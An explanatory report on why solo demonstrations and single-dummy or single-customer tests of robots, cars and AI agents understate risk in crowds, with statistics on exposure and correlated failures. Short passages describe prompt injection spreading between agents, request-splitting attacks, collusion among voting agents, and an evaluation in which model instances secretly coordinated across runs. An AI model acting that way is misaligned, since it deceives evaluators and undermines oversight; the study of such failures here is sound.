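# What solo demonstrations of robots and AI agents miss about safety in crowded deployment

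## What does a solo demonstration show, and what does it leave out?

Developers of robots, self-driving cars and AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, such as sending messages or running code) usually show and test them with one person nearby, or nobody, and then deploy them among many people and machines. For example, a humanoid robot on a stage might hand a cup of coffee to one person, who stands where the engineers expect, holds out a hand and waits. In a station hall during the morning rush, a child might run under the same robot's arm while two customers reach for one cup, the queue pushes forward and a cleaning robot crosses the same strip of floor. The people are behaving normally and the robot is as good at handing over a cup as it was on the stage, but the demonstration included none of these situations.

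The example is invented, but it is close to what manufacturers already advertise. According to TechCentral.ie's *Robots can pour cocktails and run marathons* (2026), the Chinese companies AgiBot and Matrix Robotics market robots that greet visitors, serve coffee and give tours, but engineers at a Boston robotics summit were more cautious.

A *party* is any person or machine whose behaviour can affect the system, or whose behaviour the system can affect. This includes users, bystanders, other robots, other AI agents and remote operators. Operators are easy to overlook. When Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event in October 2024, people were pretty clearly controlling them from elsewhere, according to Understanding AI (2026). If so, a guest who took a drink was dealing with two parties, the robot and an operator the guest couldn't see.

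A *solo demonstration* is a demonstration or test in which the system faces at most one other party. *Crowded deployment* is use in which many parties are present at once and respond to the system and to one another. Their responses matter as much as their number. In February 2026, the Chinese company Unitree put people and humanoids on stage together at the Spring Festival Gala in Beijing to perform a synchronised martial arts routine. The stage was full, but a synchronised routine works because everybody does what they rehearsed. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is comparatively easy for a robot because "the floor doesn't do anything." Commuters move and react, which can lead to an *interaction failure*, a failure that appears, or becomes more likely or more harmful, because several parties act on one another.

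### What one success can prove

People use demonstrations as evidence both that a system can do a task and that it will not hurt anyone while doing it. A single genuine success is enough to establish the first claim, but the second covers every occasion when the system could hurt someone.

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 everyday tasks for robots, including opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Three and a half months later, the startup Physical Intelligence announced that it had demonstrated ten of them. The demonstrations showed that a robot could do those ten tasks, even though it succeeded only 52% of the time, according to Understanding AI.

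To judge the risk of harm, we need to know the *exposure*, the number of occasions on which a given failure could have happened, such as encounters with a group of ten people. Hours and miles are poor substitutes because a robot can work a thousand hours in an empty hall without encountering a single group of ten.

Suppose the robot spills hot coffee on someone in a fraction $p$ of its encounters with groups, and that the encounters are independent. The chance that $n$ encounters in a row pass without a spill is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in a hundred, a single encounter goes well 99 times out of 100, so watching one go well is almost no evidence that $p$ is smaller. At that rate, the chance of a run without a spill falls below 5% only after about 300 encounters. These encounters have to be with groups, because 300 handovers to single customers without a spill would limit only the estimate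 for single customers.

*Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (Brooks, 2025) allows at least ten years of steady improvement between a laboratory demonstration and a robot that works 99.9% of the time, and ten more years for each further nine. Even at 99.9%, a robot that serves a thousand cups a day fails about once a day. This rule of thumb rests on one person's experience, that of Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, and robots now learn much faster than they did for most of his career. In August 2026, for example, the company Generalist announced a model that can complete a new task after one human demonstration. Faster learning shortens the time to a first success, but it doesn't reduce the number of encounters that somebody has to observe afterwards.

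Researchers also disagree about which conditions a safety claim should cover. The Verge quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng as saying that many self-driving teams could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick at a crossing, that a pogo stick in the middle of a highway was another matter, and that developers should work with government to ask people "to be lawful and considerate". Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, objected that this abandons the promise of cars that fit into streets as they are. Ng has a point, since every driver already relies on other people following the rules. But if a car is safe provided that bystanders behave, its safety claim includes an assumption about bystanders that a test with one briefed volunteer doesn't check.

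*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda for AI safety, defines verification as showing that a system meets its specification, and validation as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. If the specification is "hand the cup to the person in front", a solo demonstration helps to verify that the robot meets it. The demonstration doesn't help to validate that specification for a hall where six people are in front of the robot.

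### Performance and competence

Nearly everyone who watches a robot on stage hand a cup to a person standing still concludes that it can do more than that. In his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks attributes this mistake to a habit that works well on people, which is to infer someone's general competence from their performance on one occasion. A stranger who gives clear directions in a foreign city can probably also explain how to pay on the bus. Someone who says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park will know roughly how far a Frisbee flies, and that a three-month-old cannot play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer questions about either, and viewers wrongly credited them with everything a person would need to know to write it.

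The example is dated, since current models answer Frisbee questions without trouble. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks also said in 2024 that large language models cannot reason at all, a claim that later progress has made outdated. His narrower point still holds, and people who build robots agree with it: abilities that go together in humans don't necessarily go together in machines. Understanding AI quotes Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, admitting that he is poor at judging what is impressive in robotics. He said robots can do acrobatics that are very hard for a human, while picking up a Coke can turns out to be "very, very difficult".

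Assuming that a robot that can do one task also has a person's related abilities is more dangerous in a crowd. A human waiter who can hand a cup to one customer has spent a lifetime among other people, so nobody thinks to ask whether the waiter can tell who ordered, or will pull back an arm when a child runs under it. In a robot, each of these is a separate ability that somebody has to build or train, and a solo demonstration requires neither.

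Staging further hides the gap between a demonstration and deployment. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks describes graduate students nursing a robot through its laboratory demonstration, and videos that reach the news without a count of how many takes they needed. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) calls the current home demonstrations "humanoid theater", performed on film sets with wide clear walkways and no humans around. He notes that company videos don't show people close to a walking humanoid unless a big table stands between them. He advises keeping three metres away from a full-size walking humanoid, because its motors pump a lot of energy into keeping it upright, and in a fall that energy goes into fast-moving metal legs. Brooks co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has an interest in the matter. But Agility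 Robotics, which makes humanoids with legs, also keeps its deployed robots in safety enclosures away from workers.

### Four ways a crowd can matter

If the robot does fail in the station hall, the crowd will often not be the cause. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of systems in which several language-model agents work together, and distinguishes four roles that interaction can play in a failure. The review covers software, and mostly deliberate attacks on it, but the distinction also fits robots and accidents fairly well.

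An *inherited* failure is one that would have happened even if the robot or agent had been working alone. A few of Agility's robots in the field once fell over when they crouched, then worked perfectly once they stood up again. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over time, until crouching pulled a cable loose and straightening pushed it back in. The fault took thousands of steps to appear, but it could have happened with nobody nearby. A software equivalent is prompt injection, in which an agent reads a web page containing a hidden malicious instruction and obeys it. If an agent is vulnerable to this when it works alone, it will also be vulnerable in a group.

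Interaction *amplifies* a failure when the failure was already possible and other parties make it more likely, more widespread, longer-lasting or more damaging. A hospital robot that stops in an empty corridor delays some laundry. Brooks warns that the same stop can keep a critically ill patient from treatment if nurses are pushing the patient down that corridor. Interaction can also amplify prompt injection. An agent that follows an instruction planted in a web page can pass it to other agents or write it into shared memory, where it remains after operators shut the first agent down.

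Other failures occur only in combination. Agility plans to let its humanoids out of their enclosures with a rule that they slow or stop whenever a human gets too close. Under a cruder rule, a robot might stop for anything within a metre. It would pass a test with one pedestrian, who could walk around it, but two such robots meeting in a narrow passage would both stop and stay there, with people piling up behind them. Among software agents, an attacker can split a harmful request into fragments that each look harmless, so that the harm appears only when the system combines them. Yang and colleagues single out one study of this attack because it tested the fragments both separately and together, and so could show that the combination caused the harm.

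Some failures can be described only when more than one party is involved. With a single customer there is no queue, so it makes no sense to ask whether a robot serves people out of turn. Collusion also requires more than one agent. If three agents vote on whether a payment is genuine, and two of them have secretly agreed on their votes, each vote looks proper by itself but the majority is worthless as evidence. Yang and colleagues call such effects structurally multi-agent.

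If a failure persists when the other parties' influence is removed, it was inherited. If it shrinks, the other parties amplified it, and if it disappears, it arose from the combination. Queue-jumping and collusion can't occur without a group, so testing for them requires a comparison that keeps the group but changes how its members relate.

A failure in a crowd is not necessarily caused by the crowd. A robot that topples in a station hall may just have a loose cable. Yang and colleagues give this warning about their own field, where only a minority of the 44 evaluations they audited made the comparison needed to identify the cause. They add that interaction sometimes lowers risk. For example, a bystander can shout, catch the cup or press the stop button. Brooks says that anyone in a warehouse can grab and redirect a robot made by his company, Robust.AI, whereas passers-by have no way to communicate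 with a driverless car. He is a founder describing his own product, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that the number of people in a room is a bad measure of the danger in it.

### What solo tests are good for

A solo test is inexpensive and easy to repeat. Engineers can have a robot hand over a cup five hundred times with the cup and the person's hand in the same place, then change one thing and run the test again to find what causes a failure. When something does go wrong, the only person present is a volunteer who knew the risk.

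A solo test is also the right tool for finding inherited faults. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system that makes a humanoid robot copy a human operator's body movements. The robot's motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes of continuous work, and if it ran for too long it shut down and collapsed. A solo test could reveal this fault without putting a crowd at risk. Agility's cable would presumably also have come loose in an empty room if the robot had crouched enough times. A two-minute stage demonstration would have missed both faults, so the length of a solo test matters even for faults that don't depend on a crowd.

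Failure in a solo test is a better guide to how a robot will perform in a crowd than success is. A robot that drops a cup in front of one person is unlikely to do better in front of forty, unless those people help it. Researchers studying crowds also have to start with a solo test, because without that result they can't tell whether the crowd made a failure worse or the robot would have failed the same way without it.

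One way to make a solo success carry over to deployment is to keep the crowd out. Driverless airport trains run behind glass walls and platform doors, on tracks that no footpath crosses, and Agility's enclosures serve the same purpose for humanoids. Brooks recommends something similar for AI systems in general, which is to put boxes around them and control where people use them. Inside such a box, the deployment resembles the test, so the solo evidence is about as good as it looks. Station halls, city streets and networks that other companies' agents can join have no such barrier. In those places, a solo success carries over only to the extent that the failures that matter are inherited ones, and finding that out requires looking at what happened when the other parties were there.

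## How many people and machines surround a system in today's tests?

Today's tests usually involve one person or machine besides the system being tested. The standard pedestrian tests for cars use a single moving dummy, which doesn't react to the car. Robot safety standards mostly leave the number of people to the manufacturer. A typical test of an AI agent has one simulated customer, who does react, but researchers have also built dozens of tests in which several agents interact.

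### Cars and the single dummy

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, tests whether a car brakes by itself for a pedestrian. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) has five basic pedestrian scenarios, each with one dummy.

| What the dummy does | Dummy's speed | Car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walks into the road from the near side | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Adult runs into the road from the far side | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
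| Child comes out from behind parked vehicles | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Adult walks along the road ahead of the car | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h for braking, 50–80 km/h for a warning |
| Adult crosses the road that the car is turning into | 5 km/h | 10–25 km/h |

A run normally starts four seconds before the car would hit the dummy if nothing changed. For the run to count, until the car warns or brakes, the dummy must stay within 0.2 km/h of its set speed and, if crossing the road, within five centimetres of its path. A pedestrian who noticed the car and hesitated would therefore invalidate the run. The person in the driver's seat may not brake. Test staff keep away other people and objects that could disturb the sensors, and the background must be free of shapes that resemble the dummy.

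The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform at each combination of speed and impact point, and the laboratory checks a random sample. The pedestrian tests come to about 50 runs, before any repeats. That is a reasonable amount of evidence about single pedestrians, but none of the runs has two people moving at once.

A tenth of Euro NCAP's pedestrian score depends on "robustness layers", which are variations such as a faster dummy, glare or a cluttered street. *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (Euro NCAP, 2026) lists 13 cluttered scenes for the pedestrian tests. Eleven add objects such as poles, bins, bollards or stationary vehicles. The other two add a second pedestrian dummy, which stands still 1 to 1.5 metres from the moving dummy's path.

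A second dummy improves the test because it checks whether the car can pick out the person who is about to step in front of it. But it has little effect on the rating. Manufacturers support their claims about clutter with data from ordinary driving, and the laboratory runs these scenes only if Euro NCAP asks for them. The car also passes unless its result falls in the worst band, which starts at an impact speed of 30 km/h for a car travelling at 60 km/h. Because the second dummy never moves, the scene can't show what happens when one pedestrian's movement changes another's.

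The most crowded of the moving scenarios involves two other moving vehicles, one of them an oncoming car that pulls out to overtake. The independent laboratory doesn't normally run it, because of the limits of the equipment and the risk of damage or injury. Manufacturers that claim points for it supply simulations or data from their own test tracks.

The American counterpart, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, is a legal requirement rather than a rating. The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a car to be able to brake for a pedestrian at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h, and in the tests the car may not touch the mannequin. The requirement refers to one mannequin, and vehicles and stationary objects must be more than 7.4 metres from either side of the car's path unless the scenario includes them.

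The scenarios are much like the European ones. 4activeSystems, which sells test equipment, lists an adult or child crossing from the left or right and a pedestrian standing in the car's path in its *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also has a scenario in which something hides the pedestrian from view, and it corrected an error in that scenario in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

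Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but in late November 2026 NHTSA proposed extending the deadline to September 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", while the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. If Morrison is right, carmakers need more time to prepare even for a test with one mannequin.

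There is a good argument for using a dummy that doesn't react, since emergency braking exists for the moments when nobody else has prevented the collision. The dummy also makes the test harder than the street when a real pedestrian would have jumped clear. But it leaves out reactions that make a collision harder to avoid, such as a frightened pedestrian stepping back into the car's path or a parent running out after a child. None of the pedestrian scenarios includes a driver behind the car, who would have to react to the hard braking.

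Solo testing is therefore almost universal in pedestrian braking tests, but it isn't the norm for vehicle testing in general. Companies that develop driverless cars also test on public roads, where other people respond to the car, and in simulations, where simulated people may or may not respond.

### Robots and the manufacturer's choice

A robot safety standard requires the manufacturer, or the company that installs the robot, to identify the hazards in the intended use and to show that protective measures deal with them. It doesn't usually prescribe a scene with a set number of test dummies, so the number of people present in the tests depends largely on the use the manufacturer declares.

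ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision took in earlier guidance, published in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066, on robots that share a workspace with people. One way to protect those people is to make the robot stop before anybody can reach it. In simplified form, the distance at which it has to begin stopping is

$$S = v\,t + d + m$$

where $v$ is the person's walking speed, $t$ is the time the robot needs to react and stop, $d$ is how far the robot itself moves towards the person in that time, and $m$ is a margin for measurement error and for an outstretched arm. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot needs half a second, the person alone covers 0.8 metres before the robot is still.

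This calculation covers one person and one robot, and it assumes the person is walking, not being pushed forward by people behind. The 2016 guidance did apply it to everybody in the workspace. The guidance also had a sensible rule for protection that works only up to a certain number of people. The supplier, who sets that limit, has to state it, and the robot has to stop when more people come in.

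ISO 13482 covers robots that help people directly, such as household servant robots, exoskeletons and machines that carry a person. It also relies on an assessment of the intended use. Neither standard sets a crowd density (the number of people per square metre) at which every robot must pass a test.

Another standard, ISO 25785-1, is being drafted for industrial robots that have to balance, including humanoids. They need separate treatment because cutting the power, the usual emergency measure, makes them fall over. The number of people in danger then depends on how many are standing close enough to be hit, which a test on an empty floor doesn't measure.

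At public demonstrations of humanoids, far more people are often present than the robot has to respond to. In April 2025, 21 humanoids took part in a half-marathon in Beijing with about 12,000 human runners. Barriers separated the two groups, and engineers accompanied the robots along the course. The winning robot, Tiangong Ultra, finished in about two hours and 40 minutes. It mainly had to respond to one person, a member of its own team who wore a signalling device for it to follow.

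At a press demonstration in October 2025, the company 1X let the journalist Joanna Stern try NEO, its humanoid robot for the home. NEO fetched water and put a few items in a dishwasher. Hardly anybody was in view, but an operator out of sight, wearing a virtual-reality headset, controlled everything the robot did. With an operator involved, this wasn't strictly a solo demonstration. It was also weaker evidence about NEO's own judgement than a solo demonstration would have been, because the operator supplied the judgement.

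Robot football is a better exception. In June 2025, also in Beijing, teams of three humanoids played matches without human control. Each robot had to respond to several others that were responding to it, and some collided and fell. Spectators stayed off the pitch, though, so the matches did not test how the robots behave among people.

For humanoids, the claim describes the best-known demonstrations fairly well. The standards don't require solo tests, since a manufacturer that declares a crowded use has to consider its hazards. But companies seldom publish how many people took part in their own trials, so outsiders can't count them.

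### AI agents and the single customer

When an AI agent is tested with only one other party, that party at least usually responds to it. A standard example is tau-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024. The agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline, using the business's rules and tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings. A second language model plays the customer and has private instructions, such as to return one item and exchange another. When their conversation ends, a program checks whether the business's database is in the correct state.

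The benchmark also measures consistency with pass^k, the probability that the agent completes the same task in all of $k$ separate attempts. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in eight attempts is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. This makes pass^k a better measure of reliability than a single successful conversation. But each attempt is a separate conversation with its own copy of the database, so two customers never compete for the last seat on a flight.

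A successor from 2025, τ²-bench, also gives tools to the simulated customer. In its telecoms tasks, the agent has to talk the customer through changing settings on the customer's own phone. This is more realistic because the agent has to keep track of what the customer does, but it still deals with only one customer.

Testing an agent by itself can also make it look more dangerous than it is. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) criticises a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers judged current models unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Suppose a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only $0.2 \times 0.3$, or 6%, of hazards, compared with the 20% the researcher would miss alone.

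The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the two making different mistakes. If the assistant misses every hazard that the researcher misses, the pair still misses 20%. The researcher may also pay less attention because the assistant is there. If the share of hazards the researcher catches fell from 80% to about 33%, the benefit would disappear. Radpour recognises both problems, and cites a clinical study in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% after AI support, so the benefit can be real. Neither testing the AI alone nor testing the researcher alone can show whether it exists in a particular laboratory.

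### Tests with several agents

Researchers test agents in groups. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Multi-agent risk is a primary target of nine of them, the most for any of the ten kinds of risk in the catalogue.

These benchmarks cover different situations. PsySafe gives one or more agents in a group a "dark" personality and measures whether dangerous behaviour spreads to the others. AgentLeak tracks private information through the messages and shared memory of agents in 1,000 scenarios, from healthcare to law. In MAGPIE, agents must work together on a task while hiding some of what they know from one another. Colosseum tests for collusion among agents that allocate hospital resources, distribute tickets or schedule meetings. SafeAgents runs four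 existing safety benchmarks on systems with different divisions of labour, and on a single agent for comparison.

Safety researchers now test groups of agents, but the tests don't closely resemble deployment. All nine benchmarks run in sandboxes (isolated test environments) and give the agents only a fixed set of tools. Li and colleagues found none that tests how one agent's error cascades through a production system. This is partly a weakness of the whole field, since 34 of the 40 benchmarks use sandboxes. It probably matters more for groups, because a fixed set of tools also limits how agents can affect one another.

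Yang and colleagues used broader criteria for their audit of 44 works that mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Only 18 of the 44 report exactly how many agents took part. In 42 of the works, the membership is fixed from the start, while the other two let the system create a limited number of new agents as it runs. These tests therefore provide little evidence about networks that strangers' agents can join and leave.

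Few of the works include the comparison needed to show whether the group made a difference. Twenty-one cover a failure that could also happen to a single agent, but only six of those also include a test of the attack on one agent. Thirty-six, including some of those 21, cover a failure with no meaningful single-agent version, and only twelve of the 36 compare different relations within the group, for example by cutting a line of communication.

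AI companies' published safety tests include less multi-agent testing. A company usually releases a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and the tests it went through. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson wrote that these cards contain no multi-agent tests, with two exceptions. One is the card for Anthropic's Opus 5, which has some basic tests of what the model can do in a group. The other is Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. This is weaker evidence than the two audits, because Anderson doesn't list the cards behind the claim and works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes research on this subject. However, a company could easily disprove the claim if it were wrong.

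System cards also don't cover all the testing that companies do. Anderson describes an experiment that Anthropic published separately, in which several agents worked on one codebase with conflicting instructions about which programming language to convert it to. This was a crowded test, because each agent's work interfered with the others'. The claim about solo testing is therefore much stronger for release documents than for research on agents as a whole.

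A test sometimes has more parties than its designers intended. The UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026 that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs, and had used accounts that other agents had created. According to Anderson, the agents should have been independent in these settings. The runs could all reach the same public websites. To count the parties in such a test, evaluators have to check what each agent can read and change, as well as how many agents they started.

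## Why can risk grow faster than the number of parties?

Each new party can affect everybody already present, so the number of relationships grows faster than the number of parties. One robot and one person make one pair. One robot and 20 people make 20 robot–person pairs, but the people can also bump into, follow or distract one another. That adds 190 pairs of people, for a total of 210. In general, $m$ parties make

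$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

pairs, because each party can pair with $m-1$ others and multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice. With 40 people instead of 20, the robot–person pairs double to 40, while the total almost quadruples to 820.

Which pairs to count depends on the type of failure. If a coffee robot spills a drink on the customer it is serving, without anyone else being involved, only the robot–person pairs count. If two customers reach for the same cup, the problem could arise between any pair of customers. There are no such pairs with one customer, one pair with two customers, and 190 pairs with 20. Pairs also matter when AI agents can all message one another, because any agent can pass a bad instruction to any other.

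In a large space, most pairs of people never come close enough to affect each other. Suppose 20 people stand at random in a hall of 100 square metres. About six of the 190 pairs will be within a metre of each other. With 40 people in the same hall, about 25 pairs will be that close. There will be only about 12 if the hall is also twice the size. Doubling the number of people quadruples the close pairs only if the density doubles too.

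### The chance of at least one failure

Rare failures become likely in a large crowd even if nobody affects anybody else. As with the coffee spills, if each of $n$ encounters has a chance $p$ of failure and they are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another, all of them go well with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

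For a failure that happens once in a thousand encounters, so that $p = 0.001$, the results are:

| People, each with one encounter | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

With 500 people and a 0.1% chance of failure per encounter, the chance of at least one failure is 39%. The average number of failures is 0.5 (500 times 0.1%), but some crowds of 500 will have two or more, so fewer than half will have any. The average number of failures grows in proportion to the crowd, while the chance of at least one grows slightly more slowly. The crowd affects the risk here only by adding encounters. The chance would be the same if the 500 people met the robot one at a time in an empty room, so these are not interaction failures.

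### What a clean record can rule out

In practice nobody knows $p$, and the evidence is often a run of tests in which nothing went wrong. Surgeons faced the same problem when some of them began to report series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a formula from the statistician Hanley, now known as the rule of three. If none of $N$ patients has a complication, the true complication rate could still be as high as about $3/N$.

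To derive the rule, find the failure rate at which a clean run of $N$ trials would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives $N\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/N$. If the true failure rate were higher than $3/N$, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20, which is what "95% confidence" means here. The approximation is good for more than about 30 trials. For a single trial, the exact equation gives $p = 0.95$, so one successful handover on a stage rules out only failure rates above 95%.

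A robot that has met 1,000 people one at a time without failing has a much better record. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on its failure rate per encounter. But if the rate is that high, the chance of at least one failure in a busy morning of 500 independent encounters is $1-0.997^{500}$, or about 78%.

The 78% is close to the worst case that fits the evidence, not a forecast. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three in further calculations compounds its pessimism. A forecast requires an assumption about how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests. If all rates from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely, the chance of at least one failure in the next 500 encounters is about 33%. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, makes it about 18%. *The Role of Informative Priors in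 Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything already known about the risk, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting advice. But developers may not know much about the risk from a new robot in a new kind of crowd.

All these figures concern failures that can happen with one person. If a failure needs at least two people, such as two customers pulling at one cup, a solo test includes zero relevant trials. Since $(1-p)^0$ equals 1 whatever $p$ is, even a million solo trials would give no bound on this failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any claim that no harm occurred how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. A solo test can include many trials over a long period and still use a method that cannot detect a failure that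 needs two people.

### How many miles are enough?

In the best-known application of this arithmetic, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

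The cars in Google's self-driving project, which later became the robotaxi company Waymo, had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a death. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate as high as about 200 times that of human drivers.

Safety is also easiest to demonstrate when the cars have a perfect record. If their death rate were similar to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that they were 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. More common events require much less driving. The failure-free distance for reported injuries was only 3.9 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would also need other methods, such as simulation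 and tests of particular scenarios.

Later calculations use the same method with different targets. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets the target at half the human death rate, using a more recent estimate of that rate, and doubles the resulting distance as a safety margin. The result is about 844 million miles without a death.

The distances no longer look impossible. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. By its own comparison, it had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets, or about three crashes instead of 58. That is strong evidence of a benefit. It took far fewer than 11 billion miles because the difference was much larger than 20% and the measure included serious injuries as well as deaths.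 But Waymo drove these miles in cities where it was running a taxi service. Kalra and Paddock were right that a company couldn't realistically drive that far before releasing its cars to the public.

Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets, not freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company paused freeway rides nationwide in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones prompted California regulators to intervene. These may not have been interaction failures, but they illustrate the problem with having no relevant trials. Miles driven on city streets, however many, don't establish an upper bound on a car's failure rate in a freeway construction zone.

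### When failures are linked

The formulas so far work only if the encounters are independent, and in crowded deployment they often aren't. Suppose a company runs 500 robots, each with a 0.1% chance of breaking down on any given day. Over 1,000 days it can expect about 500 breakdowns. If the breakdowns are independent, at least one robot breaks down on 39% of days, and ten almost never break down on the same day. If all the robots share a software fault that stops them together, the company might have 999 days with no breakdowns and then one day when all 500 stop.

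The average number of breakdowns is the same in both cases, and the link between the robots makes days with any breakdown much rarer. But a repair team that can easily handle one or two stopped robots can't handle 500, and customers can't switch to another robot when none works. Correlated failures can therefore do much more harm than the same number of separate failures. In a robotaxi fleet, they can also overload remote assistance.

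Groups of AI agents can be linked in the same way. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share weaknesses and fail on the same inputs. They also warn of conformity, in which agents reinforce one another's mistakes instead of checking them. Like the laboratory assistant that misses the same hazards as the researcher, an agent that copies another's mistakes adds no protection, and its agreement makes the error look more credible.

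Links between failures also weaken the evidence from tests. If a failure depends on something that all encounters on a given day share, such as the lighting or a software update, a thousand clean encounters over ten days amount to only ten independent trials. The exact version of the rule of three then gives an upper bound on the chance of failure of about 26% per day, instead of 0.3% per encounter.

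People in groups can also make one another safer by warning, shielding or correcting each other. Suppose the coffee robot is about to spill a drink and each of 20 bystanders has a 10% chance of noticing and shouting in time. If they notice independently, the chance that nobody does is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, so the bystanders prevent roughly seven spills in eight. This benefit also depends on independence, because 20 bystanders who are all looking at the departure board may be no more use than one.

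### Feedback and limited capacity

In a crowd, parties react to one another's reactions. For example, a robot stops suddenly, the person behind it swerves, someone else steps back to make room, and the robot detects that person and stops again. This *feedback* can turn a small increase in crowding into a large increase in risk.

Suppose each person close to a disturbance has a 10% chance of reacting in a way that creates another. If there are $k$ people close to each disturbance, it causes $r = k/10$ new ones on average. Each of those causes $r$ more, so the average total, including the robot's first stop, is

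$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

as long as $r$ is less than 1. With five people nearby, the total is two disturbances. With nine it is ten, so fewer than twice as many neighbours produce five times as much disruption. With ten or more, the sum has no limit, and the disruption can keep spreading until it runs out of people or somebody calms things down. Real people don't react with fixed probabilities, but the same reasoning explains why an infection can die out in one town and spread through another where people meet slightly more often.

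Software agents can pass on errors in a similar way. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which trading agents in an electricity market follow one another and make prices volatile. The scenario shows how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The paper also notes that the behaviour of the parts, good or bad, doesn't always carry over to the whole. Feedback can also calm a crowd. If people slow down when they see a robot slow down, they leave larger gaps, and the next sudden stop becomes less likely.

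Risk can also rise abruptly when robots and people share limited capacity. Suppose several robots and people use a lift that can make an average of 60 trips an hour. In a simple queueing model, where requests arrive at random and trips vary in length, the average time from calling the lift to finishing the trip is $1/(60-a)$ hours, where $a$ is the number of requests per hour. At 30 requests an hour, that is two minutes. At 54 it is ten minutes, and at 59 it is an hour. Somebody who tests the lift with one robot will not see these delays. Corridors, charging points, human supervisors and the free floor space that robots need to plan paths can become scarce in the same way.

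### Proportional, faster or slower growth

Risk grows faster than the crowd only if a larger crowd raises the risk to each person, makes new kinds of failure possible, or increases the harm when several failures coincide. Links between failures can't alone make the chance of at least one failure grow that fast. If each of 500 people has a 0.1% risk of being hurt, the chance that anyone is hurt is at most 50%, however closely the failures are linked.

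| Growth of risk | When to expect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | Each person adds one more encounter, and nobody changes the risk to anybody else | A robot spills drinks on a fixed share of the customers it serves |
| Faster | Density rises, reactions spread, capacity is nearly exhausted, or failures that coincide do extra harm | Twice as many people in the same hall make four times as many close pairs |
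| More slowly | People correct errors, barriers keep them away, or the number of encounters has a ceiling | A robot can serve 30 customers an hour however long the queue is |

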